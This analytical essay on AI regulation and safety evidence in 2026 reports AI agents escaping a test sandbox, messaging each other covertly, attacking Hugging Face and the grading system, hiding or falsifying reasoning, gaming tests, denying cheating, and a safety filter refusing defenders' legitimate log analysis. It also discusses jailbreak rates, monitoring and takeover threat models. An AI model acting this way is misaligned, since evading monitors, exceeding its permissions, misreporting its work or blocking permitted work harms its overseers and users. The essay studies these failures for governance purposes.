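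But the evidence that pledges have displaced legislation is weak. Trump said the reason for the withdrawal was that he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI, which is a reason to oppose regulation with or without pledges. An administration that dislikes regulation will tend to favour voluntary agreements, so pledges and a lack of legislation would appear together even if neither caused the other. The pledges also did not stop California and New York from passing their laws. According to Just Security, those states are the only American jurisdictions with enforceable duties for frontier developers. A bill that lost votes because legislators thought a pledge had made it unnecessary would be much better evidence.

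### What the companies ask governments to do

Several developers now ask for binding rules. Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing before release and a single body, under American leadership, to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They differed over how much power the government should have. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would model the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerages.

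*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. The table summarises the findings. Microsoft's entries come mainly from a document it published in 2023.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks | Other requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test frontier models and block a release | Independent assessors, with random assignment | Whistleblower protection; a 15-day limit for reporting stolen weights; no federal override of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
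| OpenAI | A stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the existing federal testing body; no stated view on whether it should halt releases | Independent audits, required by state law | State laws as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google | A new body, funded by industry and supervised by government, to which developers certify their own models | Annual audits by established firms | Procedural protections for audited companies |
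| Microsoft | A regulator that licenses the deployment of models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing | A way for operators of critical infrastructure to disengage a misbehaving system |
| Meta | No review before release; companies would give the government partly trained models and technical staff | None mentioned | Cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents |

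Of the five, only Anthropic and Microsoft clearly ask for a public body with the power to stop a release. Google's proposed audits would at first check whether a company had followed its own stated process. That would help outsiders see a breach, but the developer would still decide what to promise. OpenAI's plan depends heavily on funding for CAISI, whose $15 million budget the think tank Third Way considers too small for systematic testing.

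These positions can also change. *The three challenges of AI regulation* (Wheeler, 2023) reports that Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Two years later he told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to a summary quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (thezvi). By July 2026 he again wanted testing before release. A company can revise its request for regulation as easily as its safety policy, so legislators shouldn't count on its support to last until a bill comes to a vote.

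### Do the large companies want rules that burden smaller rivals?

Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that suit themselves. Experts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want those two companies to design the rules.

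The suspicion has a sound economic basis. Suppose a law requires an audit that costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. The large company could sincerely support the law and still profit from it.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has made the charge most forcefully. He signed up to the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 (Axios, 2023), and Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which he wrote in September 2026, accepts that AI needs guardrails. But he objects to a few dominant companies writing the safety standards, deciding how fast the technology advances and asking for relief from competition law while they do it, an arrangement he calls a cartel.

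Gomez's main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the SEC gave three rating firms special status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. Companies paid these firms to rate their bonds. Twenty-five years later, Gomez writes, there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The comparison is a good warning about how AI auditors are chosen, particularly under the White House accord, where each developer hires its own, but it isn't an argument against binding rules in general. Published criteria would have let other firms compete, and random assignment, which Anthropic proposes, would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor.

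Supporters of regulation reply that legislators can limit the duties to the largest developers. According to Constantin, none of the three chief executives' plans calls for a broad crackdown. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under such rules a small company would pay little or nothing, which largely answers the complaint about cost.

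The reply does not settle who writes the rules. Tech Policy Press observes that Google's plan reserves the new regulator for one category of harms and leaves the rest mostly to existing law, so a company can shape regulation by deciding what counts as exceptional. A size limit also does not address the requested relief from competition law, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An agreement among the leading developers to slow down would affect their customers even if every small developer were exempt.

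The companies' disagreements also count against the simplest form of the charge, that review before release mainly protects incumbents. If it did, Meta should want it. Anthropic would also be among the first to have a release blocked by the agency it proposes. The charge is more convincing against particular features, such as the exemption from competition law or an audit market open only to established firms, than against regulation as a whole.

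Toner and McCauley share some of Gomez's concern. They want policymakers to act independently of the leading companies and avoid rules that disproportionately burden smaller ones, according to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*. Protecting smaller companies can conflict with their wish to bind careless developers. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, a company below the revenue limit could build one without being subject to the duties its larger rivals face. Legislators could instead base the duties on what a model can do, but then small companies would have to pay for tests to find out whether the duties apply to them.

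## The case that neither guidelines nor present laws are enough

In the autumn of 2026, several of the best-known people in AI argued that the safety practices needed for much more capable systems do not exist yet. If they are right, a company could keep every promise it has made and still be unprepared, and a law requiring the same practices would not help much. SB 53 can hold a large developer to its own safety framework, but that framework cannot include methods that nobody has developed yet.

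People inside and outside the industry hold this view. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. In October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In November, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. Later that month, Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release.

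Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. AI systems may soon be able to cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.
2. Nobody has a proven method for controlling systems that capable.
3. At the present speed, developers will probably build such systems before anyone finds a method.
4. Slowing or stopping would give researchers time to find one, without creating a worse danger.

The people who make this argument want different things. Amodei wants developers to keep training models, but at a pace that leaves time to make each one safe and lets outside evaluators confirm it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms immediately and not resume until their security is good enough to prevent theft. Bengio wants a slowdown. His letter is also partly a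 recruitment appeal, since he wants AI researchers to move to organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that stays under human control by design. Some of the employees in Mills's report think the control problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely.

### How soon could the danger arrive?

Amodei says two developments changed his mind. AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

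Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar tendencies might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Christiano warns of something worse, a takeover in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as one person would be against the US military. He puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He puts the chance for the next year alone nearer 10% than 1%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

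These figures are personal judgements, and nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that present agents can act against their instructions in a coordinated way, but weaker evidence that they will soon be able to do catastrophic damage, since that depends on how quickly their abilities grow. Still, even someone who thinks Christiano's figure is ten times too high has a reason to want better methods before going further. A 1% chance of an event that killed a tenth of humanity would be as bad, on average, as the certain deaths of about 8 million people.

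### Does anyone know how to control a much more capable model?

Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Mills's sources largely agree, telling her that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, some of which had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

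Part of the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model can also learn better ways to cheat. Monitoring is getting harder too. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning before it acts, but Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Christiano said models can also become aware that they are being tested and change their behaviour, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

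The sources in Mills's report are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models they describe. Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic contradicted them on the main point when it replied. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Amodei is more hopeful than many of the sources. He believes AI can be built safely, and that careful choices in training, inspection and release can make the risks very small, though never zero. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

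Today's measures can be useful even without a proven method for controlling a superhuman machine. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, has to stop a person with bad intentions, which doesn't require solving that control problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the best current practice "woefully inadequate" for what is coming but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Dropping them because they will not contain a future model would make misuse easier now and gain nothing.

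Safety checks may become less reliable as models improve, and adding more of them may not help. Suppose three separate checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. But a model that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over could pass all three for the same reason, so together they could miss it as much as 10% of the time, the same rate as a single check. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many existing schemes will then "go out the window".

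Partial measures can also do harm if they make a company overconfident. If a new monitoring system halves the danger from any model, but the developer then feels safe enough to train one that would be three times as dangerous without it, the danger ends up 50% higher than before. Bengio, who has a similar worry, thinks company safety work does too little to slow the race because the companies' main goal is to ship the next model.

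### What would developers do with the extra time?

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because there was not much to study. Models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the worrying behaviour, so researchers can investigate it. He believes one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

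This is plausible, but nobody knows how long the research will take. A developer that waited for proof of control might wait indefinitely, because there is no agreed test for when the problem is solved. Christiano's proposal is easier to end because it depends on better security, which outsiders could test by trying to break in. He estimates that fixing security would take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If the companies slowed down later for safety, an adversary could steal that work and race ahead. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view.

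Many supporters of a slowdown want only a mild one. Dean Ball signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 calling for developers to pace the frontier. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports Ball as saying that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Sam Altman of OpenAI also says that pacing does not mean stopping. A mild slowdown would be easier to agree on and would require developers to give up less, but it would give researchers less time than a stricter one. Taken literally, Bengio's standard that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" would be far stricter, because no developer can bring the risk to zero.

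Some people at the companies have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use, which would prevent misuse by customers. But Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and a model can still be stolen or escape its controls while its own developer is using it.

### Would a careful developer's pause help a careless one?

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. In June it argued that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. This is probably the most common objection to pausing, and it depends on an assumption that people seldom state.

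Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 15% chance. If both continue and their risks are independent, the total risk is about 19%. If the careful developer stops, the total risk falls to 15%, even though the careless developer now leads.

The result changes if the careful developer makes its rival safer by staying in the race. If the rival's risk would be 25% without this influence, a pause raises the total risk from 19% to 25%. The objection also holds if only the first company to build a very powerful system matters, because a pause would then replace a 5% risk with a 15% one.

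Amodei's case for continuing relies on influence of this kind. He says that he asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also expects well-built AI to help defend against AI that others build carelessly. But he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some influence without leading. Mowshowitz takes this concession as a reason for Anthropic to race less hard.

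Governments apply the same reasoning to countries. The Trump administration does not want to lose the American lead over China, and Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States can slow somewhat and still stay ahead if it also restricts China's access to advanced chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would slow China too, in part because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The United States would then lose less of its lead by slowing down, but it would still lose some, since Chinese developers also do their own research.

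Bengio rejects the race argument altogether. He thinks the evidence shows that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build such systems safely. Being first is worth a great deal if a careful builder could keep control of the system, but very little if a takeover would be equally bad whoever built it. The dispute about China is therefore partly about whether anyone could control the technology.

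### Who would check that developers had slowed down?

Critics of voluntary guidelines complain that outsiders can't see a breach and nobody can punish one. A slowdown would have the same problems, probably worse, because a company that secretly kept training while its rivals waited could gain a decisive lead.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in an essay that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This shows that a leading developer can pause without waiting for the others. But the essay named no outside verifier, and a rival deciding whether to match the pause would want more than OpenAI's word.

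Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, as some banking regulators do. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly argues in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers can find flaws, but changing a company's behaviour also requires measurement standards and a duty to fix what they find. An embedded evaluator could at least tell rivals whether a training run was under way, which is most of what they would need to know to keep a temporary agreement.

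They would also have to agree on what to limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and hoped that this would help with future pacing. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the scores are not comparable because each lab measures perplexity on its own code.

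Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A limit based on pretraining alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equals because their pretraining scores are almost the same, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability.

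An international agreement would be harder to check. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic's June proposal pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors could find and count missiles, but EM360Tech notes that training runs are harder to detect than missile silos because the same chips and data centres also do ordinary AI work. Bengio, who wants treaties for AI, recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

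The need for verification weakens the case for a voluntary slowdown much more than the case for a compulsory one. It also makes timing important. Christiano warned that an AI system resisting human control could recruit allies and confuse people about who was responsible, so a government that waited for unmistakable proof of danger might find it harder to act.

### What the companies proposed and what stood in the way

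In September, Amodei set out several possible international agreements, from most to least feasible (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Countries could ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release. It would be harder to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". A full slowdown or pause would be hardest.

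Altman welcomed embedded evaluators and said OpenAI would adopt them too. Rubio-Licht reported that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal to require such evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that American and leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last two go well beyond SB 53 because they would limit how fast a company could advance even if it fully followed its own safety policy.

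The main political obstacle to a slowdown in the United States is the President, who opposes one. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible "in theory", but that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement, but a hotline does not limit what either country builds. US competition law may also prevent rival companies from agreeing to slow down.

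Money is also an obstacle, and it has led some observers to doubt the companies' sincerity. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June proposal. Karpf complains that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, which has since gone ahead. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

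Some former employees of the companies give the same warning. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "playing with our lives". Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

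## Whether the recommended practices prevent serious failures

Benton's suspicion that Anthropic owes its cleaner record partly to luck is hard to test, because a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year even at a careless company. Suppose a developer has a 2% risk of causing one each year. Its chance of going five years without a catastrophe is 0.98^5, or about 90%. If following every guideline halved the yearly risk to 1%, that chance would be about 95%. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the guidelines had halved the risk should therefore be about 51% confident after five years without a catastrophe. It would take nearly 150 such years to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 2%.

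Combining several companies' safety records helps only a little, because models change so fast. If a chatbot caused no serious failures in 2023, that is poor evidence about the safety of a 2026 agent that can break into other companies' computers.

Researchers cannot tell whether the guidelines prevent serious failures simply by comparing developers that follow them with developers that don't. Developers that follow them may also have more money, larger safety teams and more outsiders looking for faults, and any of these could explain a better record. A worse record may only mean that a company looks harder for incidents and admits to more of them.

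Tests give results without a long wait, but they measure a model's behavior rather than the harm a safeguard prevents. Researchers can count the dangerous questions a filter blocks but not the attacks that would have followed, since most people who ask such questions will never build a weapon, and the few who might could try another model. So most of the available evidence is about intermediate steps, such as blocking questions, and its quality varies a lot between practices.

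### Filters against misuse

The evidence is best for filters. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. Their classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) says it could do this alone and at "reasonable costs", but gives no figures.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers reported tests of an earlier version of the classifiers. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks tried on a Claude model, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The protected model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing power. Human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding one method that worked on most of the forbidden questions, though the prototype refused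 too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack an improved version, one participant found such a method within days.

Those tests were run by a developer on its own product, but the security startup Gray Swan has published outside tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* since December 2026. Its researchers try to get help with chemical and biological weapons from 54 models and report the chance that a model's safeguards fail on a single attempt. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, that chance is 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons.

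A determined attacker will try more than once. If attempts succeeded independently, someone who made 20 of them would have about a 69% chance of getting past safeguards at least once if they fail 5.7% of the time, and about a 25% chance if they fail 1.4% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker's chances rise if they learn from each failure and fall if the developer closes their account. But even developers with a good filter need staff who notice repeated attempts and act on them.

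The average refusal rate can also mislead, because refusals fall mostly on people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Hugging Face staff investigating the July 2026 attack on their company asked a leading commercial model to analyse the attack logs. According to ThreatDown, a security vendor, the model's safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own servers.

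An attacker blocked by one company's filter can switch to a model without one, so the filter lowers the total risk only to the extent that unfiltered models are less capable. This benefit shrinks as open models catch up. Filters clearly make it harder to misuse the models that have them, and large developers can afford the expense. No one knows how many attacks filters have prevented.

### Capability thresholds

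A threshold reduces risk only if a developer can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic found that it couldn't do this for biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly and easily, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but these results aren't strong evidence of high risk. A model may answer every question from a virology textbook correctly and still be little help to a novice who cannot keep a cell culture alive.

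A wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, should answer this better. Anthropic supported an extensive one but describes the results as still ambiguous. It attributes this largely to how long such studies take, because by the time one ends, developers have more powerful models than the one tested.

Trials of this kind are also hard to make large enough. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 10% to 25%. If the model raised the success rate only to 15%, they would need nearly 700 in each group, and few laboratories could train and supervise 1,400 novices. That smaller increase could still matter a great deal if many people had access to the model.

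Thresholds can be useful despite this. If a developer adds safeguards whenever it is unsure, as Anthropic did, the threshold still triggers precautions even though it fails as a measurement. That policy is reasonable while the safeguards are cheap, but it is much harder to sustain when the next set would be very expensive or when no company can yet build it. Anthropic points out that RAND considers the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible". A developer facing a vague result and a very high cost has a strong incentive to read the result optimistically. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

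Testing before release has become less reliable, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it was two years ago, whatever threshold the developer uses. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is cautious about safety frameworks. It treats the frameworks that companies published or updated in 2025 as growth in the industry's commitments, not as evidence that risk has fallen. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant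 evidence gaps". The frameworks may still reduce risk, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

### How often models cheat

A model can cause some failures without a malicious user. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

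Cheating rates varied widely among the 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

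This is good evidence that capable agents need not cheat often. Something OpenAI and Anthropic do in training appears to reduce cheating a lot, and other developers could presumably learn to do the same.

These results are much weaker evidence about safety policies. Google DeepMind made both Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%. A gap that wide within one company must be due more to how its staff built and trained each model than to the company having a safety framework. Researchers who compared only each company's best model could easily attribute a difference to the framework when it had another cause.

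A low rate can also conceal a serious problem. A model that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat 160 times in 20,000 runs, and an average does not distinguish a deleted file from a break-in. The case for measuring petty cheating is that it signals larger problems where the stakes are higher, a view expressed in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some support comes from Anthropic research from August 2026, cited by InternetUA, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But the link may not hold for every model, particularly one that can recognise a test.

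Results from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, also suggest caution. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Two months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's then newest model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than the company's two earlier models. This does not contradict Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, because that is a different model and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. Still, a buyer who saw only Gray Swan's figure would think better of that family of models than one who had also read AISI's report.

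### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure so far began during a safety test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some found ways to exchange messages and get online, then searched other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, for the answers to their test.

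OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Redwood Research reports that the test launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face. At most a few per cent of the agents were enough to carry out the attack.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

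The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
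| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity | The evaluation continued |
| 4–8 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage | The security team closed some gaps and rebuilt the affected system, and testing resumed |
| 8–12 July | Agents regained contact and internet access, then entered Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own test |
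| 19–21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

The most important missing check was monitoring. OpenAI already had automated systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring".

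OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result is encouraging but probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI had already used its investigation to improve the monitors and so was partly testing them on an attack they had been adjusted to catch. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The alert of 27 June came about two weeks before the breach, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists that alert among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

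OpenAI has since tightened its procedures as well as its software. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is probably at least as useful as a better monitor.

The agents were also running without most of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' models. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is closer to an experiment than most evidence on safeguards because it compares one model on the same kind of task with and without protection, though OpenAI was testing its own model.

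Guidelines recommend testing models with their protections reduced, which makes the test more informative but also makes the agent more dangerous. This is safe only with strong isolation and close monitoring, and a company that does it without them could end up worse off than one that never tests. AISI avoided the problem in its September evaluation by having AI models simulate the whole setting, so that no attack could reach a real computer. It had reason to be careful because it had already reported an incident of unauthorised behaviour in its own cybersecurity testing.

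Isolation, another standard recommendation, was in place and failed. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about. An auditor checking in June for a tested environment could have truthfully recorded that OpenAI had one.

Part of the cause was the agents' training. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The agents had also learned to keep going when a task was hopeless. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. Most guidelines offer much less guidance on how to reward a model than on how to test it afterwards. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*,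 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### What staff had warned of

Two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried a New York Times report. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Outside security researchers said OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports of other weaknesses.

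OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that it had slowed some of its AI work (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

These emails are better evidence for monitoring than OpenAI's later reconstruction, because investigators can nearly always find a check that would have prevented an accident after it has happened. The two employees identified the gap before anything had gone wrong, and OpenAI later acknowledged it. Their warning also suggests that the failure had less to do with a lack of knowledge than with priorities, which a longer list of recommended practices would not fix.

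Monitoring, with a firm rule for stopping, would probably have prevented this breach or at least cut it short. But this is a single case, studied because it went badly. Nobody has a matching list of tests that ran without monitors and ended harmlessly, or of tests where monitors were running and missed something, and one case is not enough to estimate how often the same measures would prevent future breaches.

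### Evidence that would settle the question

Lesser incidents, unlike catastrophes, are common enough to learn from statistically. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from test environments, inventing results and trying to hide what they had done.

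Developers can use incident counts of that size to test whether a safeguard works. Suppose they recorded 44 independent incidents one year, all adopted the same safeguard, and recorded 22 the next year with the same amount of use. If the safeguard had no effect, a fall that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. By comparison, they would learn almost nothing from five years without a catastrophe.

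The incident count would have to be comparable from year to year, which is difficult because better monitoring finds more incidents. A company that improves its safety may therefore appear to be getting worse. Developers would need to report how many runs they monitored and how closely, along with the near misses that a safeguard caught. They would also need a common rule for counting, since the Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident or 700.

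Reports would be more useful if outsiders established the causes. METR wants independent investigations that record which models were involved, the conditions they were working under and which safeguards were active. The Hugging Face inquiry came fairly close to this. Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Redwood calls this "an excellent precedent", but OpenAI admitted the researchers voluntarily.

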